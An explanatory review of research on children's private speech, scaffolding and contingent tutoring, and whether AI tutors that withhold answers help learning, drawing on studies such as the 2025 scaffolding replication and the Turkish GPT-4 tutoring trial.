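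Each child first pretended to visit an ice cream parlour with their mother. The researcher then told the child to carry on playing while the mother filled in questionnaires in the corner. The mother answered if the child spoke to her but otherwise kept quiet. Two cameras recorded this free play, which lasted five minutes on average. About a week later, at school, a researcher asked each child about pretend friends. The people who coded the speech didn't know which children had one.

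| Average utterances per session | With a companion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Covert (whispers, mutters, lip movements) | 3.02 | 1.00 |
| Covert, without outliers | 1.94 | 0.84 |
| Audible talk about the play | 4.89 | 4.31 |
| Audible pretend talk and dialogue | 2.60 | 2.22 |
| Audible pretend talk and dialogue, without outliers | 1.46 | 2.05 |

Only the difference in covert speech is reliable. It remained when Davis and colleagues controlled for the family's social position, the child's vocabulary, how much the child talked and the length of the session. Six children muttered far more than the rest, and five of them had companions. Without those six, the difference is about one extra mutter in five minutes.

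The result for pretend talk changes direction when three unusual children are left out, so it can't support a conclusion either way. The children with companions may have whispered their pretend dialogue, which nobody could then code. One child whispered an entire one-sided conversation, with gestures. The covert category also included anything the transcribers couldn't understand, so a child who mumbled would have looked advanced.

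The study can't show what caused what, because it measured the companions and the private speech within about a week of each other. Talking with a companion may help children develop inner speech. But a child who already hears two sides of a conversation in their head might turn one side into a character, or a love of pretending could lead to both the companion and the private speech.

Davis and colleagues doubt that private speech came first, because many of the companions that mothers knew about had appeared before the age when private speech usually peaks. But the children who had kept these companions longest didn't mutter any more than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that practice explains the link. Davis and colleagues suggest that having a companion at the right age may matter more than having one for a long time. Researchers would have to follow children from the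 age of two or three to find out.

Even if imaginary companions help, an AI companion might not. The five-year-old in the pretend café asks "What do you want, Teddy?" and then answers "I'd like strawberry, please" in Teddy's voice. A talking teddy would give that answer instead of the child.

### When does muttering count as conversation?

To count private speech, researchers have to decide whom each remark is for, and they can't ask a five-year-old after every sentence. Davis and colleagues used outward signs instead. They counted a remark as social if any of the following was true:

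- The child made sustained eye contact with the mother or the researcher, or otherwise involved her by looking at or touching her.
- The mother or the researcher did something that involved the child within two seconds of the remark.
- The remark was on the same topic as what she had just said, or addressed her by name.
- The remark came less than two seconds after another social remark.

They counted everything else as private. Rivera Valdez and López Cortés used a similar rule, counting a remark as social if it came within two seconds of someone else's.

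The rule works well enough when the adults in the room keep quiet. But suppose the five-year-old with the blocks makes four remarks in half a minute: "Big one first", "Where's the blue?", "Too wobbly", and a mutter. Next to a silent toy, all four count as private speech. If a talking toy responds to each one after a second, and the coder treats the toy as a partner, all four count as social speech, even though the child has said the same words.

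Remarks that the toy doesn't answer can also be counted as social instead of private. If the child mutters "there" one second after the toy stops talking, the mutter counts as social, even if the child wasn't listening. The children in the ice cream study averaged about eleven private utterances in five minutes, so a toy that answered everything could eliminate most of the private speech count without affecting the child's thinking.

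A coder who applied the original definitions literally would make the opposite mistake. Davis and colleagues recognised only the mother and the researcher as social partners, and they counted talk addressed to toys as private. That makes sense for a stuffed animal that can't reply. But under the same rule, a child's side of a long conversation with Gabbo, the soft robot in the Cambridge study, would count as a large amount of private speech. A researcher could therefore appear to show that an AI toy either eliminates private speech or greatly increases it, depending on the definition chosen before the study.

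### How to tell a real loss from a change of label

There seems to be no direct test yet of whether a talking device changes how much children talk to themselves. Xiao and colleagues note that research on children's actual use of generative AI toys remains limited, and existing studies have looked at other things. But some toys respond to speech that isn't addressed to them. When Dangol and colleagues let children aged 6 to 11 play with Curio's toys, a boy tickled one and remarked that it didn't react. The toy replied that it couldn't be tickled. Although the boy wasn't talking to himself, a toy that answers his remark would presumably also answer a child who asks himself, "Where's the blue?"

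Under Vygotsky's theory, an AI companion could plausibly either encourage private speech or disturb it, depending on how much it talks and when. If private speech comes from conversation, as the theory holds, more conversation should give the child more to draw on. Davis and colleagues cite studies that found delays in private speech among children from low-income Appalachian families, in a culture where adults and children talked little, and among children with a history of abuse. These findings fit the theory, though the children's lives also differed from others' in many other ways. But a child who always gets a reply has less time alone to take over the adult's part of the conversation.

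A good study would randomly assign children to different versions of the same toy. One version would stay silent, another would answer only when addressed, and a third would answer everything. Coders would listen to recordings with the toy's voice removed, so that its replies couldn't influence them. They would judge whether each remark was private speech by what the child did before any reply could arrive, such as looking at the toy, saying its name or pausing for an answer. The researchers could also apply the two-second rule to the same recordings. If only the two-second rule showed a drop in private speech, the drop would come from the rule and not from a change in how the children spoke.

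The most important measurement would come later, when every child would work on a new puzzle with the toy out of the room and the same quiet adult present. Since no toy could reply, the two-second rule would apply equally to all the groups, and any difference between them would be real. But a fall in audible private speech could still be a good sign, because it also happens as children move on to inner speech. The researchers would therefore need to record muttering and puzzle performance too.

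| Compared with the silent-toy group, children later, without the toy, ... | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| talk to themselves as much and plan as well | No lasting effect; any earlier fall was an artefact or ended with the toy's chatter |
| talk aloud less, mutter more and plan as well or better | Faster progress towards inner speech |
| talk aloud less, mutter no more and plan worse | A real loss |

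A study of this would need the children to live with the toys for at least several months, because private speech changes over months and years. Three- to six-year-olds would be the best age group, because private speech is most common at that age.

### Robots that get children talking

Some researchers have built robots to make children talk more about their thinking. In *Thinking Aloud with a Tutoring Robot to Enhance Learning*, Ramachandran and colleagues (2018) divided 52 school-age children into four groups, who worked on problems with or without a robot and with or without thinking aloud. According to a later summary in *Robot Duck Debugging* (Parreira, Gillet and Leite, 2023), the robot gave tutoring notes and reminded children to keep talking.

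The robot improved children's learning as measured right after the session, while thinking aloud improved it as measured about a week later. With only about thirteen children in each group, this difference in timing may not be reliable. If it is, the more lasting benefit came from the children's own talking, and the robot contributed by keeping them talking. Children with a robot were more engaged and more willing to think aloud.

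University of Twente's *Primary school children benefit from learning with a social robot* reports a similar result from a task about balance. Children put pots of different weights on a beam and explained what happened, either to a tablet or to ZENO, a robot that can wave and change its facial expression. Both devices gave the same task and replies. The children talked for longer to the robot, mentioned more relevant facts and linked more of them together. The university takes this as a sign that they understood the subject better. It might be, but people also explain more fully when they think someone is interested, and the comparison as described didn't include a later test.

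Thinking aloud on request isn't quite private speech. The child is talking to a listener, in sentences the listener can follow, whereas private speech gets shorter and harder to follow as it develops. On Vygotsky's account, such conversations could still help, because children might later ask themselves the questions the robot used to ask. Neither experiment checked whether children did this.

In *Self-Talk with Superhero Zip*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to teach self-talk directly. Ten pairs of siblings, aged five to ten, spent a week with a voice app in which a superhero encourages children to talk to themselves constructively when something goes wrong. Five children described negative self-talk before the week, and all five described positive self-talk afterwards. However, the study had no comparison group, and children who have just heard five lessons on self-talk know what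 answer the interviewer wants. Fu and colleagues also noticed that siblings whispered to each other before answering the app, discussions that would have been cut short if the app had responded at the first sound.

Some programmers explain faulty code to a rubber duck, because going through it step by step often reveals the mistake. Parreira and colleagues compared a giant rubber duck with a robot that mostly listened, nodding and saying "hmm". They recruited 101 people aged 14 to 76 and analysed data from 90. Participants thought aloud with either the duck or the robot while doing a logic quiz and ranking survival equipment for a crash on the moon. The robot made no detectable difference to how much people talked, how many quiz questions they got right or how hard they found the work.

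Everyone in that experiment had something to talk to, so it can't show whether the duck itself helped. Children may also respond differently from adults, and Parreira and colleagues point out that Ramachandran's team found children talked more with a robot. Still, the result is a reason not to pay for a device that nods and hums until someone shows that it works better than a teddy bear.

### Leaving room for muttering

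Nobody has tested how an AI companion should best handle private speech, but the research suggests a few sensible defaults. The first is to work out whether the child is talking to the companion. Wording alone isn't enough to tell. "Which one should I put next?" looks like a request for help, but Davis and colleagues give it as an example of a question that children ask themselves. The child's gaze, use of the companion's name and a raised voice are better clues, though a toy without a camera can't detect gaze. A button that the child presses to talk would be simpler and would avoid recording private speech just to identify it, but a three-year-old may forget to press the button.

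When the companion can't tell whether a child is talking to it, it should usually stay quiet. If it ignores a question about where the blue block is, the child can ask again, but if it answers when the child was only talking to himself or herself, the child loses the chance to find the block unaided. The companion should lean towards replying when a child sounds hurt or frightened, because a needless reply does little harm and silence could do a lot.

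Waiting also helps, because children often answer their own questions. The two-second limit is a convenience for people coding recordings and shouldn't become a toy's reply time. A toy could wait until the child stops working and looks up, or asks again. But a child may think a silent toy is broken. The girl who couldn't get her Curio toy to tell a story shook it, asked if it was awake and decided that it didn't work. A small light could show that a quiet toy is still on.

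Finally, the companion shouldn't praise, correct or ask about muttering. When a child mutters "too wobbly" and takes the top block off, the companion has nothing useful to add. A child who hears "Great planning!" learns that someone is judging remarks that weren't meant for anyone. The three- and four-year-olds who commented more when they had company were already adjusting their talk to an audience. Praise might well get children to talk more, but they would be doing it for the toy's benefit.

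## How does scaffolding work, and how good is the evidence for it?

When a child gets stuck, an AI companion has to decide what to do. The best-known advice is to use scaffolding, which means reducing the help as the child improves. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s by watching a tutor help children build a wooden pyramid.

### One tutor and 21 blocks

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes how a tutor worked with 30 children aged three, four and five on a 21-block puzzle. Each child had to push pegs into holes to make layers of different sizes, then stack the layers from largest to smallest. The tutor let the children do as much as they could by themselves, gave verbal help before physically stepping in, and decided what to do next based on how the child had just done.

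Wood, Bruner and Ross identified six things the tutor did, which they called functions of scaffolding. Most of the examples here are invented.

- **Recruitment** means interesting the child in the task. The tutor shows the child a finished pyramid and asks if they could make one too.
- **Reducing degrees of freedom** means leaving the child fewer choices. Wood, in *The Why?*, a talk to teachers in 2002, described mothers who rested a hand over a block to hide it, so that the child would concentrate on the others.
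- **Direction maintenance** means keeping the child working towards the goal. When the blocks turn into cars, the tutor asks which layer goes on next.
- **Marking critical features** means pointing out what matters, often a difference between what the child has built and what the pyramid needs. The tutor says that a block looks too small to go there.
- **Frustration control** means making mistakes easier to bear. The tutor says that this peg is a stiff one and holds the block steady.
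- **Demonstration** means showing how to do a step. The tutor joins one pair of blocks and leaves the next pair to the child.

In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick points out that three of scaffolding's six functions are about motivation and three are about thinking, and that people who use the idea today often forget the motivational ones. A companion that gave only well-graded hints would leave out motivation too.

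Wood, Bruner and Ross also thought that a child must be able to recognise a solution before producing one. Three-year-olds can see that a finished pyramid is right long before they can build one, so they know what the help is for. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, adds that a builder needs the same scaffolding for every similar house, whereas a child should need less help with each pyramid. The help is meant to build the child's understanding, which matters much more than the finished pyramid.

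Vygotsky never used the word "scaffolding", and the 1976 paper didn't mention him, though people often credit him with the idea. Bruner had written the introduction to an English translation of Vygotsky in 1962, so Vygotsky probably influenced the work indirectly. According to Stone, Courtney Cazden first made the link to the zone of proximal development explicit in 1979. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, recalls hearing about scaffolding as a student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory around 1975, whereas most Western psychologists learned of the zone from a collection of Vygotsky's essays published in 1978. The two ideas therefore need separate evidence. A particular way of scaffolding could fail even if Vygotsky was right about how children develop, or work even if he was wrong.

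The 1976 study carefully describes what a skilled tutor did, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that children learned more because of the tutoring.

### One step up, one step down

The tutor's habit of adjusting to the child became a rule, and psychologists call help that follows this rule *contingent support*. Applying it requires a scale of how much the helper takes over, and Wood's scale has five levels.

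| Level | Kind of help | Example with the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General encouragement or comment | "You have a go." |
| 2 | A specific suggestion in words | "Why don't you find the next biggest blocks?" |
| 3 | The same, plus pointing | The tutor points to where those blocks are |
| 4 | Setting up the next action, often as a choice of two | The tutor holds out two blocks and asks which one fits |
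| 5 | Demonstration | The tutor joins the blocks while the child watches |

The rule can be written as a short algorithm:

1. Give help at the current level and see what the child does next.
2. If the child fails, go up one level, to at most Level 5.
3. If the child succeeds, go down one level. Below Level 1, say nothing.
4. Repeat until the pyramid is finished.

The level rises by one after each failure, up to Level 5, and falls by one after each success, down to Level 0, which means saying nothing. Here is how it might go with a three-year-old girl.

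| Turn | Level | Help | What the girl does | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The tutor invites her to have a go | Bangs two blocks together | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Asks her to find two big blocks of the same size | Picks up a big one and a small one | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Asks again and points to the matching block | Picks it up | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Suggests pushing the peg into the hole | Joins the blocks | 1 |
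| 5 | 1 | Says that's great | Finds another pair and joins it | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Says nothing | Puts a small layer at the bottom | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | Says "I'm not sure about that" | Swaps it for the largest layer | 0 |

At turn 7 the girl finds and corrects her own mistake after only a vague expression of doubt. The same remark at turn 2 would probably have meant nothing to her. Between turns 3 and 6 the tutor goes from pointing to staying silent, which is *fading* on a small scale. Over several weeks, the tutor should also start with less help. Pea notes that it would look strange for a parent to keep arranging a task for a child who could already do it alone.

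The rule is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Suppose that at turn 2 the girl ignores the request for big blocks and correctly joins two middle-sized ones. She hasn't done what the tutor asked, so the rule seems to call for more help, but she has made a useful part of the pyramid. Wood advises following the child's plan unless the step the tutor had in mind has to come first. The tutor therefore has to recognise a good move that nobody suggested. Wood designed the toy and had tried it with more than 600 children aged three to five, and some of them still came up with solutions he hadn't thought of, such as building from the corners outwards.

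### The experiment that made the rule famous

In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rule on 32 three-year-olds in four groups of eight. An adult taught each child to build the pyramid. In the first group, the adult followed the contingent rule, moving one level up or down from piece to piece. The second group got only demonstrations, and the third got only spoken instructions. In the fourth, called the swing group, the adult alternated between the most and the least explicit help, regardless of how the child was doing. Each child then tried to build the pyramid alone.

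The children who had received contingent help did far better in this unaided test. Hendrick puts the differences at between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations. Men and women differ in height by about two standard deviations, so a short lesson in one style would have produced a larger gap than the height difference between the sexes. Stone notes that the experimenters hadn't checked how well each child could do the puzzle beforehand.

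Several small experiments seemed to agree. Stone describes one from 1991 in which 29 three-year-olds practised a jigsaw. Twenty worked with an experimenter who closely adjusted the help, and nine with their mothers, who helped when they thought it necessary. The experimenter's group improved more on other puzzles, but the experimenter was also a stranger trained to teach the task, which may have affected the result. A better test, from 1993, compared two groups of 32 pupils aged about eight or nine who were learning how a balance scale works. Those with adjusted help learned faster and remembered more. Utrecht University's page *Dr. Nienke Smit*, about the later replication project, mentions two more experiments with older children on maths and science problems. Adjusted help worked better in both, but they included so few children that the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

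Other researchers watched parents at home. In rural southern Mexico, mothers teaching their daughters to weave used words and hands together less often, and words alone more often, as the girls gained experience. Mothers playing ball with babies held out their hands to show they were ready to catch, but did so less as the babies learned the game. These observations show that parents often fade their help, but they can't show that fading made the children learn, because parents would also help less if the children were improving for some other reason.

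### What happened with 285 children

Hendrick reports that the 1978 study and the 1976 paper it built on together became one of the most cited bodies of work in educational psychology, but that nobody closely repeated the experiment for over 40 years. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) then did so with 285 three-year-olds. They preregistered the study by putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record in advance. They used the same kind of puzzle and randomly assigned each child to one of the same four ways of teaching. Hendrick adds that several trained tutors worked at 26 locations and that the people who scored the recordings didn't know each child's group.

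Smit and colleagues found no advantage for contingent teaching. When the children built the pyramid alone, all four groups did about equally well on the result, efficiency and independence. A large study can also give evidence that there is no effect. According to Hendrick, the Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, strongly favoured no difference.

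Poor tutoring doesn't explain the change. The tutors kept to their assigned method 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, and the lessons took about as long. Marinus (2024), in *Is it Instruction or Feedback*, looked at videos of 80 of the children to see whether the amount of feedback they received mattered instead. The amount varied between the teaching methods but didn't predict how well the children did.

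For this puzzle at this age, help that followed the rule worked no better than plain demonstrations, spoken instructions or a mixture given regardless of how the child was doing. All 285 children received some teaching, so the result doesn't show that help is useless.

### Why did the effect disappear?

Hendrick's main explanation is chance. Groups of eight are small, and the eight children who received contingent help in 1978 may just have been unusually keen. They tried the task far more often than the children in the replication, while the other three 1978 groups performed much like their counterparts in the replication.

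I doubt that luck is the whole explanation, although small samples do exaggerate effects. If the teaching method made no difference, two random groups of eight would differ by three standard deviations less than once in ten thousand experiments. That calculation allows for some children being keener than others. Something else about the contingent group was probably different. For instance, a tutor who expected the method to work may have unintentionally encouraged those children more warmly. Nobody can check that now, but it's one reason it matters that the replication used several tutors, and scorers who didn't know how each child had been taught.

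Smit suspects that attention played a part. She told Hendrick that many of the three-year-olds lost interest, that their language varied widely, and that the older ones did much better. Contingent help may only work if the child and the tutor can attend to the same thing for long enough. When Smit wrote to Wood, he replied that young children's lives had changed a lot since the 1970s, though he still thought preschoolers could learn the task. But the children in 1978 were also three, and if today's children were less attentive, the other groups should also have done worse than in 1978, which they didn't. Attention can explain the result only if contingent teaching depends on it more than demonstration does, which is possible and could be tested in an experiment with five-year-olds.

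Both studies used the same crude definitions, so the definitions can't explain why the studies disagree, but they may explain why the rule doesn't help much. The rule requires the tutor to classify everything the child does as success or failure. Some children in the replication were shy and didn't start, which could have meant that they were failing or that they were thinking. Others asked for more help as soon as they had received some. The scale is also questionable, because it treats a demonstration as more controlling than words. A tutor who talks a child through every movement arguably leaves less to the child than one who shows a step and then sits back.

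The rule also doesn't cover when to help. In his 2002 talk, Wood said of this question, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore." He asked his audience whether they could say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle, and said he couldn't. A child who has stared at the blocks for ten seconds may be about to find the answer or about to give up. A tutor who always steps in after five seconds gives the child little practice at working things out, whatever level of help follows.

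Wood also conceded that highly contingent tutoring is rare in everyday life, and said he wouldn't design a species that could learn only with near-perfect support. Some children in his own studies had learned very well from tutors who hardly followed the rule, so designers may not need to make a companion follow it perfectly. He thought contingency mattered most for learners who were struggling. The replication's overall comparison could miss a benefit limited to those children, but that benefit would need its own evidence.

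### In a classroom

Ten years before the replication, Dutch researchers, including one who later co-wrote it, published an experiment on contingent teaching in ordinary lessons. Thirty social studies teachers took part with 768 pupils aged 12 to 15, who worked in groups of about four on a five-lesson project about the European Union. The researchers trained 17 of the teachers to find out what a group understood before helping it.

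The training raised the share of the teachers' help that was contingent from about 50% to about 80%, while the other teachers stayed between 30% and 40%. Finding out what pupils understand takes time, so the trained teachers visited each group less often. The time their groups worked alone between visits rose from about 5 minutes to about 10, compared with just under 4 for the other teachers' groups.

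More contingent help didn't produce clearly greater gains on either knowledge test. The pattern on the multiple-choice test was more complicated when the researchers accounted for how hard pupils said they had worked.

| Time groups worked alone | Help linked to greater gains on the multiple-choice test |
|---|---|
| Short | Less contingent |
| Long | More contingent |

This may be because a group left alone for ten minutes needs help that fits its problem, while a group that sees the teacher every few minutes can manage with help that doesn't. But I wouldn't rely much on this interaction. It didn't appear on the second test, and it disappeared from the first when the researchers left effort out of the analysis. Adjusting for effort is also risky, because the teacher's help may itself have changed how hard the pupils worked. The pupils did appreciate contingent help more, which has some value,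 although a child can appreciate help without learning more from it.

Unlike a teacher, an AI companion never has to leave to see other groups, so its help would be more like the frequent visits, where contingent support seemed to have no advantage. If that pattern is real, getting a companion to leave a child alone for a while might matter as much as choosing the right hint. No one has tested this with young children, who may wander off if left alone for ten minutes.

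### When a computer follows the rule

A computer can follow the rule every time, whereas the human tutors in 1978 and in the replication followed it only about 70% of the time. In *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, Wood and Wood (1999) built the rule into QUADRATIC, a program that taught algebra to 42 pupils aged 14 and 15. If a pupil made a correct move after a Level 3 hint, the next hint was at Level 2. If the pupil asked for more help instead, the program gave a Level 4 hint.

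The difficulty was deciding when to help. A human tutor can see whether a silent pupil is thinking, confused or distracted, but the program could only detect inactivity. Other tutoring programs stepped in after a fixed time or number of mistakes. Wood and Wood thought this arbitrary, so QUADRATIC gave hints only when pupils asked for them.

That solution put the pupils who most needed help at a disadvantage. Those who knew less at the start corrected their own mistakes less often, 33% of the time against 59% for the others. They were also less likely to ask for help after a mistake, 11% against 27%. Help worked about equally well for both groups, and was followed by a correct move about 60% of the time. Among pupils with similar knowledge at the start, those who waited longer before asking tended to learn more. They may have used the time to explain the problem to themselves.

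Two pupils show how hard it would be to improve on this with a simple rule. Hazel made one of the largest gains, although she asked for help continually, even on easy problems, and nearly any designer would have wanted the program to refuse her. Max also asked quite often, but he made many errors, at one point 13 in a row, and was among those who learned least. Nobody could have told from the number of requests which of them was in trouble. Because every pupil used the same rule, the study can't show whether the rule helped them learn.

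More evidence comes from reviews that combine many studies, although these cover a much wider range of computer support. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) covered science, technology, engineering and maths, from secondary school to adult learners, and found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations, which is substantial in education. Some of the less rigorous studies reported larger benefits, so the true figure may be lower. A later meta-analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), found benefits in every age group it covered, with the largest among adults.

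These averages support giving learners structured help on a computer. They provide little evidence about the one-step rule, because "scaffolding" in this research can mean anything from a list of prompts to a program that adapts to each answer. Pea complained in 2004 that the word had become so broad that its meaning was unclear. Results from teenagers and adults studying science also provide little evidence about a four-year-old with a talking bear.

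In the pilot's most surprising result, programs that never withdrew their help did better than those that withdrew it on a fixed schedule. Whether a program used fading accounted for 30% of the variation in results. A fixed schedule takes help away from everyone at the same point, including learners who still need it, so Belland and colleagues warn designers against it. But leaving the help in place seems odd for a child who is supposed to manage without it later. Withdrawing help according to the child's progress seems the natural alternative, but it requires a reliable way to judge that progress.

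Research on newer AI systems hasn't settled the matter. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* describes a nine-week study of AI coaching for people writing in a second language. The study tested writers after the coaching ended, but it compared different kinds of prompts and did not vary how fast the help faded.

### What a designer can use

Smit doesn't want people to give up on scaffolding. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she says the method doesn't work as well as people believed, and that teachers had received it as a simple step-by-step plan when it depends on timing and fine-tuning. A designer can still reasonably aim to make help temporary, since a companion that never stops helping gives a child little reason to manage alone. But the designer shouldn't tell parents that a toy works because it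 gives more help after a failure and less after a success. The best test of that rule so far, on children of about the age that many AI toys are for, found no benefit.

The five levels are still useful for describing what a companion does. The question about the fence and the hill, from the car journey at the beginning, is close to Level 4 on Wood's scale, even though it looks like a gentle hint, because it directs the child's attention and offers two answers. That may be right for a five-year-old who has no idea where to begin. A child who had already noticed that trees go past faster than houses might need only "What else can you see moving?"

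A talking toy can't use the whole scale, because levels 3 and 5 depended on a tutor who could point to a block or pick it up. A toy without arms, or without a camera to see the blocks, has to put everything into words, and a three-year-old may not follow "the middle-sized one with the hole on the left". If the child doesn't understand, such a toy would do better to suggest fetching a parent than to give a longer explanation. Wood observed that even human tutors tend to repeat themselves in more and more detail, which makes the message harder to follow.

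Wood and Wood suggest also using the levels to measure how much help a child needs. A child who finishes a puzzle after one vague remark is further on than one who needs five demonstrations. A companion could record the level of help the child needed each time and check whether it falls over the weeks. A fall would be encouraging, but without an unaided test it could also mean that the child was getting used to that toy's hints.

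In the replication, the demonstration group did as well as the contingent group, so a company that has built an elaborate system for adjusting hints should compare it with a toy or video that shows the step once and then lets the child try. If children do equally well on their own afterwards, the cheaper version is enough.

When a child is stuck, Smit advises teachers to stay and tolerate "the discomfort of seeing a child struggle." A machine feels no such discomfort, so waiting should be easy for it. Noticing when a struggle has stopped being useful is harder, and none of these studies produced a rule for that.

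## Does holding back the answer help a child learn?

A six-year-old who is stuck on 8 + 5 asks an AI companion for the answer. The companion could say "thirteen", or it could ask how many more the 8 needs to make 10, which leaves the child most of the sum to do. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who built computer tutors for school maths, called this choice the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help takes away the practice, while too little leaves the learner guessing, which wastes effort and may put the learner off. Koedinger and Aleven didn't think anyone could yet predict the right balance for a given learner and task.

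Contingent support was one attempt to set the right amount of help automatically, but with three-year-olds it worked no better than plain demonstrations. Several AI tutors now follow a simpler policy of giving hints and holding back the answer.

### Why working it out can help, and when it doesn't

Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had undergraduates read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered slightly more, 81% against 75%. A week later they remembered less, 42% against 56%. People also remember a word better after completing it from a clue, such as "hot" and "c___", than after only reading it. A companion that supplies every answer removes both kinds of practice, even though it may seem to teach better for the first few minutes.

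Even a failed attempt can be useful. In a method the learning scientist Manu Kapur calls *productive failure*, pupils first try to invent a way to solve a problem they haven't learned to solve, usually without success, and then a teacher explains the standard method. In a 2014 experiment with Indian ninth-graders learning about standard deviation, those who tried first calculated it about as well as those who had the lesson first, but they understood the idea better and applied it better to new problems. Kapur argues that the attempt shows pupils what they don't know and prepares them to notice what matters in the lesson.

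Beginners often learn more from studying a *worked example*, a problem with every step of the solution written out, than from solving the problem themselves. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper gave some pupils solved algebra problems to study, each followed by a similar one to solve. Other pupils had to solve all the problems. The pupils who studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Sweller's explanation is that a beginner looking for a solution has to keep so much in mind that little attention is left for learning the method. As learners gain skill, the advantage shrinks and can reverse. AI can also write worked examples. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 adults, scores rose by 17% with worked solutions from ChatGPT and by under 2% with no help.

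Age seems to matter as well. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies that compared problem-solving before a lesson with problem-solving after it. Pupils who tried the problems first did better by 0.36 standard deviations on average, but in grades 2 to 5, roughly ages 7 to 11, the results favoured having the lesson first. Younger children usually have fewer ideas to try, so the case for holding back the answer is probably weaker at six than at fifteen. It is stronger when the child already knows the facts the problem depends on. A six-year-old who knows that 8 and 2 make 10 can use the hint about 8 + 5, but would otherwise have to guess.

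### The trial in Turkey

The best-known trial of an AI tutor that holds back answers took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the trial, which tested nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, aged about 14 to 17. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one from the practice.

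Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with a plain chat version of the language model GPT-4, or with a version instructed to give hints without revealing the solution. Only the practice differed between the groups. The table gives average marks. For each AI group, the mark is the average for pupils who had only books and notes, plus the estimated effect of that AI version.

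| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

In relative terms, plain GPT-4 raised practice marks by 48% but then lowered exam marks by 17%. The hint-giving tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam marks. Pupils' most common message to plain GPT-4 was "What is the answer?"

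The two AI tutors differed in more than whether they held back answers. Teachers had given the hint-giving tutor the correct solution to every problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. Plain GPT-4 had only the problem, and when Bastani and colleagues asked it for each answer ten times, it was right just 51% of the time. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference between the two groups came from holding back answers and how much from the teachers' material.

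Bastani and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's wrong answers had misled the pupils. On problems where it often reasoned wrongly, pupils' practice marks fell sharply, but they had no clear extra loss of marks on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". If so, better models won't solve the problem. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, which makes them even more convenient to copy from.

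The hint-giving tutor also gave pupils no lasting advantage over a textbook. Pupils who used it scored an estimated 0.4 percentage points lower on the exam, give or take about 2.5 points, so any real gain was small. Its safeguards removed a harm that plain GPT-4 had introduced. These results give a parent good reason to choose the tutor over plain GPT-4, but no reason to buy either. Asking the pupils wouldn't have revealed this, because those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, and those with plain GPT-4 didn't notice that they had done worse.

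PsyPost warns against concluding from this trial that even a well-designed AI can't improve learning. The warning is fair because Bastani and colleagues tested only one hint-giving tutor, built on a model that is now several generations old.

### A chess program with one extra button

A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of answers on demand. Stefanos Poulidis and two of the researchers from the Turkish trial gave chess-club members a 12-week training program. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 216 players took part, roughly half of them aged 18 or under. All had already trained for a year or more.

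Everyone played chess against the computer and received the same automatic alerts when a position contained a best move, but the alerts didn't name the move. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, one randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. Players with the button improved by 30%, and players without it by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later.

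In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the twelfth. The harm came from asking for help with positions that were hard but within the player's ability. Asking about very easy or far too difficult positions made little difference. Stronger players also relied on the button too much, although those who had spent more time on chess before the study were harmed less. Many players kept pressing the button even though they knew it was bad for them.

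When players in the group without the button missed the best move, the program showed it to them and explained it. They got the answer after an attempt, while the other group could use the button to get it before trying. For a child's companion, that suggests delaying the answer until the child has tried.

Players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from practising less rather than from thinking less in each game. Chess is also unusual because a computer can nearly always identify the best move, and club players who turn up every week are very different from a four-year-old who wants to know why worms come out in the rain.

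### Adults who lose the AI, and adults who learn from it

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments with adults recruited online. Some participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. The session took about 15 minutes.

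| Final three questions | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 adults) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand, and the difference in correct answers shrank to six percentage points. The difference in skipping was then too small to distinguish from chance.

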